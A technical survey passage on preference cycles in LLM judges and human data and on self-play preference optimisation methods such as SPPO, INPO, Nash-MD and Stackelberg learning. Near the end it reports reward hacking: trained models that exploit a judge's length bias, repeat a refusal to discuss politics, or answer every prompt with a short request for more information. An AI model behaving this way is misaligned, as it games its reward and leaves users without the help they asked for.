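*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reported non-transitive preferences with GPT-4 as the judge. Leaderboards often compare every model with one fixed baseline, and the paper found that the ranking depended on the choice of baseline. Trying six different prompt templates did little to help.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, measured how often language models form cycles in the simplest case, when judging three answers to the same question. The questions called for explanations several sentences long. Each model compared each pair of answers three times, and the majority verdict counted. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-flash in 15.3%. Coin flips would produce cycles in a quarter of all trios of answers, and in half of the trios that Jahan and colleagues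 treat as testable, which exclude those where two verdicts already rule out a cycle.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured cycles and missing Condorcet winners separately in *Back to Blackwell*. For each of 100 prompts, Qwen3-14B compared $N$ responses written by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It scored each pair five times on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged over both presentation orders. In one version the judge gave a single verdict based on a checklist of criteria, and in the other it judged each criterion separately. The researchers plot the rates against $N$ and describe intransitive preferences as frequent in both versions once $N$ is large enough. Judging one criterion at a time reduced both cycles and missing winners but eliminated neither.

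*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure. Seven models answered each question from the AlpacaEval benchmark, and Qwen2.5-Max compared every pair of answers in both orders. On average, 67.96% of the answers belonged to a non-transitive group.

This is a share of answers, not of trios, and the definition of a group is broad. Yu and colleagues record a tie if the verdict on a pair changes with the presentation order, and a tie can link answers into a group. In an extreme case, a judge might rank all seven answers consistently except that its verdict on the best and the worst depends on which comes first. All seven would then count as non-transitive, even though only one of the 21 pairs is inconsistent.

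| Study | Judge | Responses per prompt | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3 | Trios that form a cycle | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4-Scout | 3 | Trios that form a cycle | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-flash | 3 | Trios that form a cycle | 15.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | $N$ | Prompts with a cycle of any length; prompts without a Condorcet winner | Cycles frequent at large $N$ |
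| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | 7 | Responses in a non-transitive group | 67.96% |

The figures conflict less than they seem to, because larger sets of responses contain more trios. If 5% of trios were cyclic, a set of seven responses, which contains 35 trios, would have 1.75 cyclic trios on average. But only Zhang and colleagues measured how often a set has no undisputed best response. In those cases, the unpenalised Nash policy is a mixture of responses instead of a single one. All of these judges are older models, so current ones may have different rates.

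### Human raters

Human preference data are poorly suited to measuring how often preferences form cycles. Finding a cycle takes at least three responses to the same prompt and a comparison of every pair, but training sets usually record only one chosen and one rejected response. The largest source in Jahan and colleagues' dataset of 1.3 million human comparisons infers preferences from votes on forum comments. It treats a comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. These preferences can't form a cycle because the preferred comment always has the higher score.

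People disagree enough for cycles to be possible. Yu and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only 65.7% between annotators on AlpacaEval. But disagreement alone doesn't produce a cycle. When Liu and colleagues simulated random ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% produced a majority cycle. The simulated populations were hypothetical, so this figure doesn't measure how often cycles occur in real ones.

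There is better evidence that pooled human preferences mix several orderings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) analysed data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. An ordering that protects children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the human choices. Another 26% fitted an ordering that protects doctors, executives and other high-status people, and the remaining 15% fitted a third. Such a mixture can produce a cycle but doesn't have to, and the analysis doesn't show how often human preferences form one.

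### Cycles as structure

Chawla and colleagues argue that language models' inconsistencies have the same origin. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, Moral Machine characters, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. The models judged every pair repeatedly, with four prompt wordings and in both orders.

They then tested whether one ordering plus independent random noise could explain the results. Under that explanation, if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 60% would break this rule without forming a cycle, because A would still usually beat C. The test rejected this explanation in nearly every combination of model and task, even when the researchers held the wording and presentation order fixed. Some of the violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose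 to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

A mixture of up to five orderings often predicted the choices better than a single Bradley-Terry ordering. Chawla and colleagues withheld all the judgments on a fifth of the pairs, fitted each model to the rest, and compared the errors on the withheld pairs. The mixture did at least as well in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. This is the most direct evidence that the inconsistencies follow a pattern, because random noise would not help to predict the withheld pairs.

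However, the gain was small or absent on jokes and cities, even though the mixture contained more than one ordering for most models on those tasks. In nine of the 28 model-task combinations, the mixture contained essentially one ordering, so something other than a mix of orderings must have caused the violations.

A pattern in the judgments also needn't reflect values worth preserving. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in one of its orderings, almost level with New York, and 41st in another. These are systematic mistakes on a question with a right answer, and a Nash policy trained on these judgments would mix right and wrong answers.

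Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, build the structure into the preference model itself:

$$\log \frac{P(y \succ y')}{P(y' \succ y)} = r(y) - r(y') + c(y,y'), \qquad c(y,y') = -c(y',y).$$

The scores $r$ capture a ranking, and $c$ is meant to capture the cyclic remainder. Balduzzi and colleagues had proved that any payoff of this kind splits into two such parts, so being able to write preferences this way is not evidence that the remainder is large.

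On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick out good responses, the extra term raised the average from 55.93 to 57.63 with Gemma-2B and from 70.10 to 70.95 with Llama-3.1-8B. Changing details of the design moved the average by up to 1.1 points, so the 0.85-point gain with Llama in particular is hard to attribute to cycles. Huang and colleagues stress the improvement on questions with several equally good answers. The scores in that category are all multiples of 1/102, so the improvement with Llama amounts to one question.

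Huang and colleagues also found that, in a trained model, the supposedly cyclic part did not meet the condition for separating it cleanly from the ranking. They concede that it may have captured some of the ranking too. They tested cycles directly only on artificial data built to contain them. The model learned the three-response cycle and also learned that a fourth response beat all three, which shows that it can represent cycles but not that people's preferences contain them.

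### Cycles as noise

If cycles come from careless or arbitrary judgments, the remedy is to clean the data. Yu and colleagues ranked the members of each non-transitive group by their number of wins and discarded the judgments that conflicted with this ranking, which removed about a fifth of the data. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge on either the full or the filtered set. On average, filtering lowered the share of answers in non-transitive groups from 64.28% to 50.50%. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference.

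That reduction is almost guaranteed, because the filtered data agree with a ranking by construction. Agreement with people is a better test, and it rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, or about four questions on a test set of around 650. If the discarded judgments had been mostly errors, removing them should have raised agreement more.

Yu and colleagues describe two sources of cycles. A judge may be unable to tell similar responses apart, which makes its verdicts close to arbitrary, or it may be weighing several criteria, which can produce cycles even without noise. Suppose a judge compares responses on rigour, vividness and richness of detail, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. If response A ranks first, second and third on those criteria, B ranks second, third and first, and C ranks third, first and second, the judge will choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time. Zhang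 and colleagues found fewer cycles when the criteria were separated, which fits this explanation, though the cycles that remained need another explanation.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) indirectly supports the noise reading. The team used human checks and model judges to select 26 million comparisons from a pool of 40 million, then trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on them. Their Llama-3.1-8B model scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for its predecessor. The score rose to 86.5 when they added the 14 million discarded comparisons with the labels reversed, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

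The gain of 12.3 points from more and better data is much larger than the 0.85 points that Huang and colleagues gained from a cyclic term with the same base model, which is a strong reason for anyone improving a reward model to work on the data first. The larger gain doesn't show that cycles are rare, because most questions on the benchmark have a clear best answer. The data selection process also relies on agreement with reward models that give each response one score. Any set of scores must contradict at least one comparison in a real cycle, so the process would tend to discard or reverse comparisons from real cycles along with mistaken ones.

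### Telling noise from structure

Repeated judgments separate random errors from stable cycles. Suppose one judge has a consistent order for three responses but picks the better of any two only 60% of the time. Another has a true cycle and follows each link of it 60% of the time. If repeated judgments are independent, the chance of observing a cycle is:

| | One judgment per pair | Majority of 101 judgments |
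|---|---|---|
| Consistent order | 24% | 2% |
| True cycle | 28% | 94% |

With one judgment per pair, the two judges look almost the same. Repeating a comparison helps only if the answers can differ, so Jahan and colleagues' three repeats remove little noise, because they were made with the model's deliberate randomness turned off. Repetition also can't remove errors that affect many comparisons at once, such as a mistaken belief about the size of Denver. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish these correlated errors from several orderings.

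The order in which answers are presented can also create false cycles. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle if it sees the pairs as A and B, B and C, then C and A. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the answers, accuracy fell by about two percentage points each for Gemini and Llama, the two judges with the most cycles, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Three models are too few to establish a link between order sensitivity and cycles, but order effects probably account for some of those cycles. They can't account for all the inconsistencies Chawla and colleagues found, which persisted when the order was fixed.

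The most useful data on human preferences would be each person's choices between every pair in a set of responses, with some pairs repeated. If a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, each person is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A by two to one. Filtering out the cycle would then discard real opinions. But if individuals contradict themselves and change their answers when asked again, much of the cycle is noise. Pooled comparisons that don't record who made them can look the same in both cases.

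## Self-play preference optimisation: the opponent and the fresh data

To train a language model towards a Nash policy, most developers use a loop. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge compares them, and training makes the winners more likely and the losers less likely. The updated model then writes the next batch.

In this self-play loop, the opponent improves along with the learner, and the learner trains on responses it has just written. Fresh responses could also help a method with no opponent, so a good result alone isn't evidence that the game helped.

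### One loop, three losses

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, call their version SPPO. One round goes as follows:

1. Take a third of a set of about 60,000 prompts and have the current model write five responses to each.
2. Have PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compare the responses with one another.
3. Average the results to estimate each response's win rate against the current model.
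4. Train on the best and worst of the five.
5. Start the next round with the updated model and new prompts.

Self-play preference optimisation compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt. Those responses stand in for the current model as the opponent, so there is no separate opponent to train.

The update comes from a classic algorithm for solving games, which multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, add a KL penalty and call their method INPO. If $\pi_t$ is the current model, $\eta$ the step size and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, one formula covers both methods:

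$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}.$$

SPPO is the case $\beta = 0$. If two responses start out equally likely and have win rates of 70% and 30%, a step with $\eta = 1$ makes the first about 1.5 times as likely as the second. INPO also pulls the model back towards the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

Nobody can apply this formula to every possible response, so each method turns it into a loss. SPPO fits the change in each response's log-probability to its estimated win rate $\hat P$:

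$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\right)^2\right].$$

INPO needs only the judge's verdict on a pair, in which $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{INPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \eta\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} - (1-\eta\beta)\log \frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)} - \frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

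Iterative DPO runs the same loop with the ordinary DPO loss, which also needs only the winner of each pair. The three methods differ as follows:

| | SPPO | INPO | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the judge | Win rate of each response | Winner of each pair | Winner of each pair |
| Model that anchors the update | Previous round's | Previous round's and the starting model | Starting model, or previous round's in some versions |
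| Where the push stops | At a level set by the win rate | At a fixed gap between the two responses | Nowhere, but it weakens as the gap grows |
| Intended target | Nash policy without a penalty | Nash policy with a penalty | RLHF policy |

The losses have different minima, but their gradients initially point in the same direction. At the first step of the first round, $\pi$, $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are identical, so the gradients of INPO and DPO differ only by a constant factor. Both raise the log-probability of $y_w$ and lower that of $y_l$ by equal amounts. SPPO does the same if the two win rates are equally far from one half.

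The step sizes used in practice are very large. Wu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1,000, so the loss for a response with a 90% win rate reaches its minimum only when training has multiplied the response's probability by $e^{400}$, which is impossible unless the probability started below $e^{-400}$. INPO's best setting corresponds to a step size of 200. As with SPIN, training presumably stays stable because each round ends long before the loss reaches its minimum.

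INPO's derivation also requires both responses in a pair to be random samples from the current model. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead used a knockout tournament to pick the best and worst of eight responses. The tournament takes only 11 comparisons per prompt, but the proof does not cover pairs chosen this way.

### Reaching the equilibrium without a game

IPO, the method that trains a policy to beat a fixed distribution of responses, has no game in its motivation. Its training pairs come from a fixed policy $\mu$, and its loss has the minimiser

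$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \mu)/\beta}.$$

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* makes one change, which is to draw the pairs from the current model. The loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right],$$

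where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winner and loser of $y$ and $y'$, and the gradient ignores the effect of $\pi$ on which responses appear. Training can now stop only where $\pi$ minimises the loss on its own data. Replacing $\mu$ with $\pi$ in the minimiser gives $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\beta}$, which is exactly the condition for the Nash equilibrium of the penalised preference game.

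The updates match as well. Let $\rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ and $d = \rho(y) - \rho(y')$. Averaged over the judge's verdict, the squared loss for a pair is

$$d^2 - \frac{2}{\beta}\, d\,\Big(P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big) + \text{constant}.$$

Now take the gradient and average over pairs. Swapping $y$ and $y'$ changes nothing, so both responses contribute equally. Any term that doesn't depend on $y$ drops out, because $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ averages to zero. What remains is

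$$-\frac{4}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(P(y \succ \pi) - \beta \rho(y)\big)\nabla \log \pi(y)\Big].$$

On average, a gradient descent step on the online IPO loss is a gradient ascent step on the self-play objective, which is the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself minus the KL penalty.

A programmer who had never heard of Nash equilibria could thus end up running self-play by replacing IPO's old data with fresh samples. The algorithm can be implemented without the game, but the game describes where training can settle, which is hard to see from the loss alone. The result doesn't show that training reaches such a point, since the data change at every step and the loss changes with them.

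Fresh samples alone don't lead to the equilibrium either. The paper proves that the RLHF policy is a stationary point of online DPO if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier example of two responses with scores four points apart and $\beta = 1$, online DPO would settle at a 98.2% probability for the better response and online IPO at 61.8%. Both use the same samples and judge, so the loss determines where each one settles. As before, the gap comes from IPO's bounded payoff, not from the opponent.

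### Why play can circle the equilibrium

Without a KL penalty, the basic update can move away from the equilibrium. From the update formula, one round changes the distance to the equilibrium $\pi^*$ by

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\big[e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}\big] - \eta P(\pi^* \succ \pi_t).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, counting a draw as half a win, the even mixture wins exactly half the time against any opponent, so the last term is $\eta/2$. The model's average win rate against itself is also one half, and the exponential function is convex, so the logarithm is at least $\eta/2$ and the distance never falls.

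With $\eta = 1$ and a policy near the even mixture, each round enlarges the policy's deviation from that mixture by about 4% and rotates it by about 16 degrees. A policy that favours rock shifts to paper, then scissors, and returns to rock after about 22 rounds, when it is more than twice as far from the even mixture as when it started. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't reverse it.

A mixture of the policies can still converge because deviations in different directions average out. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, the mixture of SPPO's policies from all $T$ rounds approaches the equilibrium, and the most any opponent could gain against it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. To deploy that mixture, a developer would have to store every model and pick one at random for each response. Wu and colleagues instead evaluate the individual models, which the theorem doesn't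 cover.

Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm called Nash-MD so that the last model converges. The learner plays against a mixture of its current self and the starting model:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}.$$

They prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) + 2\eta^2.$$

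The pull towards the starting model shrinks the distance by a fixed share each round, while overshooting adds at most $2\eta^2$. If the step size decreases at the right rate, the distance after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$.

Most of the convergence comes from the pull rather than the mixed opponent. In rock-paper-scissors with an even starting model, $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, Nash-MD shrinks the deviation by about 6.3% per round near the equilibrium. INPO's update, which has the same pull but an unmixed opponent, shrinks it by 5.5%. Zhang and colleagues also prove that INPO's last model converges at a rate of $1/T$ if every response's probability stays within a fixed factor of its starting value. Munos and colleagues don't need this condition because they use the mixed opponent.

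These guarantees mean little for the runs people actually do. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the KL divergence is over two million for three rounds at INPO's penalty weight of about 0.0017. Their ablation is more informative. Removing the pull towards the starting model lowered the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 42.6% to 41.6% with a preference model as judge, and from 37.6% to 35.4% with a reward model. The pull therefore helps a little, but three rounds are hardly enough to test whether it prevents circling.

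### Changing only the opponent

Munos and colleagues trained a series of summarisation models that differ in how much of the starting model goes into the opponent. At 0% this is ordinary self-play, and at 100% the opponent is the fixed starting model. A larger language model, PaLM 2, then compared their summaries with those of an RLHF model:

| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
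|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
| 100% (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

This experiment comes closest to a clean ablation of the opponent, because the learner wrote fresh responses in every run and only its opponent changed. The self-play model beat the one trained against a fixed opponent in 78.9% of direct comparisons.

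The fixed-opponent model won 94.3% of comparisons with the starting model, fewer than the self-play model's 98.3%, even though it had trained against the starting model. This is probably because a weak opponent loses to both good and excellent summaries, as in the earlier example with three responses, so the learner gains little by improving further.

A reward model doesn't have this problem, since a two-point lead counts the same at any level. That may be why RLHF, which has no opponent, roughly tied with self-play. If so, the moving opponent fixes a weakness of using win rates as the reward.

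The advantage of the 12.5% mixture is less certain. As the weight increases, the results fall from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rise to 56.1%, which looks more like noise than a smooth effect. Mixing also changes the target here, because the deep-learning version keeps the weight fixed throughout training. The benefit disappears in the online IPO experiments, which tuned each method separately and used three random seeds. Online IPO won 51.5% of comparisons with a version that samples from such a mixture, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

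Munos and colleagues warn against ranking the methods by these numbers. RLHF used a reward model and the other methods used a preference model, so the comparison is affected by the quality of those two models. The researchers also did little tuning and gave all the game-based methods the same settings.

The tuned experiments also have problems. Online IPO beat the reinforcement learning baseline 79.1% of the time, but the researchers chose the baseline's checkpoint at 10,000 steps, then selected the other methods' checkpoints, from up to 30,000 steps, by how well they did against that baseline. Online DPO, whose updates don't match self-play, tied with Nash-MD at 52.0%. Online IPO beat Nash-MD 62.1% of the time, even though both are designed to reach an equilibrium. Online IPO learns from both responses in each pair, while Nash-MD learns from one, and their best penalty weights also differed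 greatly (1.0 and 0.008).

### Fresh data without the game

Fresh data help methods with or without a game. In the same summarisation experiments, online DPO and IPO both clearly outperformed their offline versions. The researchers note that the setting strongly favours online methods because the starting model can already write good summaries. The online runs also used prompts from the same news dataset as the test questions, whereas the study's human comparisons cover summaries of forum posts.

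To test whether SPPO's loss adds anything, Wu and colleagues ran iterative DPO and iterative IPO with the same prompts, judge and sampling procedure. Starting from a Mistral-7B model with a length-adjusted win rate of 17.11% on AlpacaEval 2.0, they got:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 |
| Iterative DPO | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 |
| Iterative IPO | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 |

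Only the first round compares the three losses on responses from the same model, and their results are nearly tied in that round. In later rounds, each method trains on responses from its own model, so the gaps between methods reflect differences in both the loss and the data.

The game doesn't explain why SPPO did better, because Wu and colleagues say IPO can also reach the Nash equilibrium through iteration, and IPO finished last. IPO even overtook SPPO in the third round on the game's own measure, the win rate according to PairRM. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers, and IPO's responses grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters on average. If so, SPPO did better on the outside benchmark because it exploited PairRM less.

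Tuning also matters. Snorkel, an existing model trained with three rounds of iterative DPO using the same prompts and judge, scored 26.39%, much closer to SPPO's score than Wu and colleagues' own DPO run came.

Using more responses to estimate win rates against the opponent made little difference to the length-adjusted score. In Wu and colleagues' third round, the model scored 28.53% with all five responses and 28.26% with only the best and worst. The unadjusted win rate fell from 31.02% to 28.22%, but the answers were also shorter.

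INPO's results are weaker evidence for the game-theoretic framing than they first appear. Three rounds of INPO raised a Llama-3-8B model's score from 16.0% to 42.6%, against 32.8% for SPPO and 28.5% for iterative DPO. But INPO still beat iterative DPO, by 37.6% to 28.3%, when the judge was a Bradley-Terry reward model, which can't produce preference cycles. That second gap must come from the form of the loss, the strength of the penalty or the tuning, which for INPO included a search over five step sizes.

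Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, studied the data directly. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If the two are drawn independently, DPO's optimum is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In their experiments, improving the chosen responses consistently helped, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Results also got better when they improved both and kept the gap in quality constant. This gives a simple explanation of the loop that doesn't involve an opponent. As the model improves, so does the best of its five or eight responses, and the next round trains on better examples.

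The claim that chosen responses matter most depends mainly on the experiments, because the formula supports it less clearly. A response that makes up 0.1% of the chosen set and 0.001% of the rejected set is rare in both, but its ratio is 100, so at $\beta = 1$ its weight rises a hundredfold.

Pan and colleagues also show that online DPO essentially reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses in a simplified setting where those responses stay fixed and only the rejected ones come from the current model. SPIN uses this arrangement, and the result agrees with the earlier gradient calculation. The result doesn't carry over to SPPO or INPO, where the chosen responses change every round. Their rejected responses are also the worst of a batch instead of random samples, so lowering the probability of those responses has an effect beyond noise.

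The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of loss. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, scored ten responses to each prompt with a reward model and called a prompt hard if the average was low. They then ran DPO on the hardest quarter, or on the same number of easier prompts. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

| Model | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts (average of three runs) |
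|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 24.23 | 29.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.96 | 28.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.31 | 34.76 |

The gap was 2.7 points for Mistral-7B, larger than the 2.1 points between SPPO and Snorkel, but it nearly vanished for the more capable Llama model. Dropping the hardest quarter of the full set slightly improved the two weaker models.

A negative result from Xiao and colleagues complicates Pan and colleagues' account. For hard prompts, Xiao and colleagues tried using the best of 20 responses as the chosen response, or taking it from a 70-billion-parameter model, and neither improved the final result. Improving the chosen response may not help if the learner would almost never write anything like it.

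Xiao and colleagues call this procedure self-play, but a reward model scores each response separately and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The procedure doesn't need a second player, so "self-play" describes only where the data come from.

### An overconfident judge

*S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces an instability in SPPO to the judge, PairRM, which often heavily favours one of two responses that mean almost the same thing. SPPO treats the win rate as an exact target, so it makes large updates based on differences that may be noise.

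Their remedy shrinks the target towards one half as the responses become more similar. If a response has a win rate of 95% and its similarity to the other is 0.9, the new target is $0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 54.5\%$. A second term pushes the model's internal representations of the two responses apart. With a Llama-3-8B model, the third-round AlpacaEval score rose from 44.79% to 46.16% with the new target alone, to 45.20% with the second term alone and to 47.46% with both.

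The evidence that SPPO is unstable is weaker than the evidence for its gains. Over three rounds with Llama-3, its score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult queries, and from 8.01 to 7.93 on the 80 questions of MT-Bench. The Arena-Hard drop is within sampling error, though Chen and colleagues call it a "severe performance collapse". SPPO's AlpacaEval score rose throughout, and with Mistral-7B it improved on all three benchmarks.

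Chen and colleagues prove that the corrected payoffs still form a constant-sum game, so it still has an equilibrium. But the fault they found is in the judge, and it would also mislead a single learner that used the judge's win rates as rewards.

### The missing experiment

None of these papers runs a comparison that would separate the effect of the opponent from the effect of fresh data in the full loop. In such a comparison, every run would start from the same model, generate fresh responses to the same prompts, and use the same squared loss and amount of tuning. The first run would reward responses for beating the current model, the second would reward them for beating the fixed starting model, and the third would use a score that doesn't depend on an opponent. That score could come from a reward model fitted to the preference model's judgements, so that all three runs rely on the same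 judge.

Munos and colleagues' experiment includes the first two conditions, but it covers a single task with little tuning, and its RLHF run uses a differently trained judge. A full test would also need some prompts on which the judge's preferences have no Condorcet winner. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry scores, all three runs have the same target without the KL penalty, and the opponent can affect only how quickly and reliably training reaches it.

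## Games in which the order of moves or the number of players matters

In the preference games discussed so far, two players choose their policies at the same time. Newer methods make one player move first or add more players. These changes can alter the policy that training aims for, although several of the resulting games still reduce to one learner.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose one rock-paper-scissors player must announce a policy before the other chooses. Announcing a single move guarantees a loss. Announcing an even mixture costs nothing, because every reply to it breaks even on average. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, from 1928, extends this to any two-player zero-sum game with a finite set of moves in which players may mix:

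$$\max_\pi \min_\mu J(\pi,\mu) = \min_\mu \max_\pi J(\pi,\mu).$$

By the minimax theorem, a two-player zero-sum game has the same value whether the first player commits to a policy first or second. The theorem also holds for other payoffs that are concave in the first player's policy and convex in the second's. Win rates meet this condition because they are linear in each player's probabilities, and they still meet it when KL penalties are added. This is why the order of moves never came up in Nash learning.

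The order of moves matters if the second player sees the first player's actual move, not just the mixed strategy that produced it. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who sees rock can play paper and win every time. Order can also matter if the game isn't zero-sum or if the payoff isn't convex in the minimizing player's strategy and concave in the maximizing player's.

### A follower that sees the answer

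Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, let the second player see the first player's answer. A leader writes a response $y$, then a follower reads it and writes $y'$, trying to have $y'$ preferred:

$$\max_\pi \min_\omega \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \omega(\cdot \mid y)}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] + \tau_F\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(\cdot \mid y)\,\|\,\omega_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid y)\big)\Big] - \tau_L\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

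The best reply to a given answer doesn't depend on how likely the leader was to write it. The follower therefore faces an ordinary RLHF problem in which the leader's answer is part of the prompt, and its solution has the usual closed form. Substituting that solution leaves the leader with a fixed score for each response:

$$r(y) = -\tau_F \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \omega_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid y)}\big[e^{-P(y \succ y')/\tau_F}\big], \qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau_L}.$$

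If both penalties are positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability, each step has exactly one solution, so the game does too. (The published proof leaves the follower's KL penalty out of $r$, but the uniqueness argument still works.) Unlike in Nash learning, $\pi^*$ appears on only one side of its formula, so the leader is just an RLHF policy with an unusual reward.

Without penalties, a response's score is its win rate against whichever response beats it most often. The leader can then always give the response with the highest score. In the earlier cyclic example, A scores 38.3% and B and C each score 30.8%, so the leader always gives A and the follower replies with B. The leader's choice doesn't depend on which responses are common in the data, whereas RLHF's does. But always giving A is easier to beat than the Nash mixture.

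Pásztor and colleagues also use the follower after training, to refine answers for a user who can ask again. Suppose three equal groups of users rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Independent samples from the Nash policy include a given user's favourite 33% of the time after one try, 56% after two and 70% after three. If the follower replies to each previous answer, it moves around the cycle, and the figures are 33%, 67% and 100%. Sampling without repeats would do equally well here, though repeats are harder to define for long texts. The follower stops helping when there is a Condorcet winner. If 60% of users prefer A to B, the unpenalised leader gives A, the follower repeats it, and the other 40% never see B.

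In the experiments, one model played both roles, and the follower's prompt contained the first answer and an instruction to improve it. The judge combined five reward models, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Win rates against a model trained with Nash-MD, the algorithm from Nash learning, were:

| Model size (parameters) | Leader's answer | Follower's answer |
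|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 51.1% |
| 3 billion | 36.2% | 49.3% |

The follower's answer takes two generations, while Nash-MD's takes one. At the two larger sizes, the second generation only made up for a weaker first answer. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that longer training or retuning might strengthen the leader.

Training the follower taught it to refine answers. When the 0.5-billion-parameter models revised their own answers, the judge preferred the revision 60.6% of the time for the Stackelberg model, 54.9% for the untrained model, 49.3% for Nash-MD and 40.3% for RLHF. But a developer could train a follower on answers from a fixed model, so these results don't show that the leader needs to anticipate the follower.

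The RLHF baseline was also weak because it had collapsed into repeating the same refusal to discuss politics. The game does not prevent this kind of reward hacking. One Stackelberg run at 1.5 billion parameters learned to answer every prompt with a short request for more information, and the judge preferred those answers to the starting model's about 85% of the time. Two of its five reward models give higher scores to short, simple answers.

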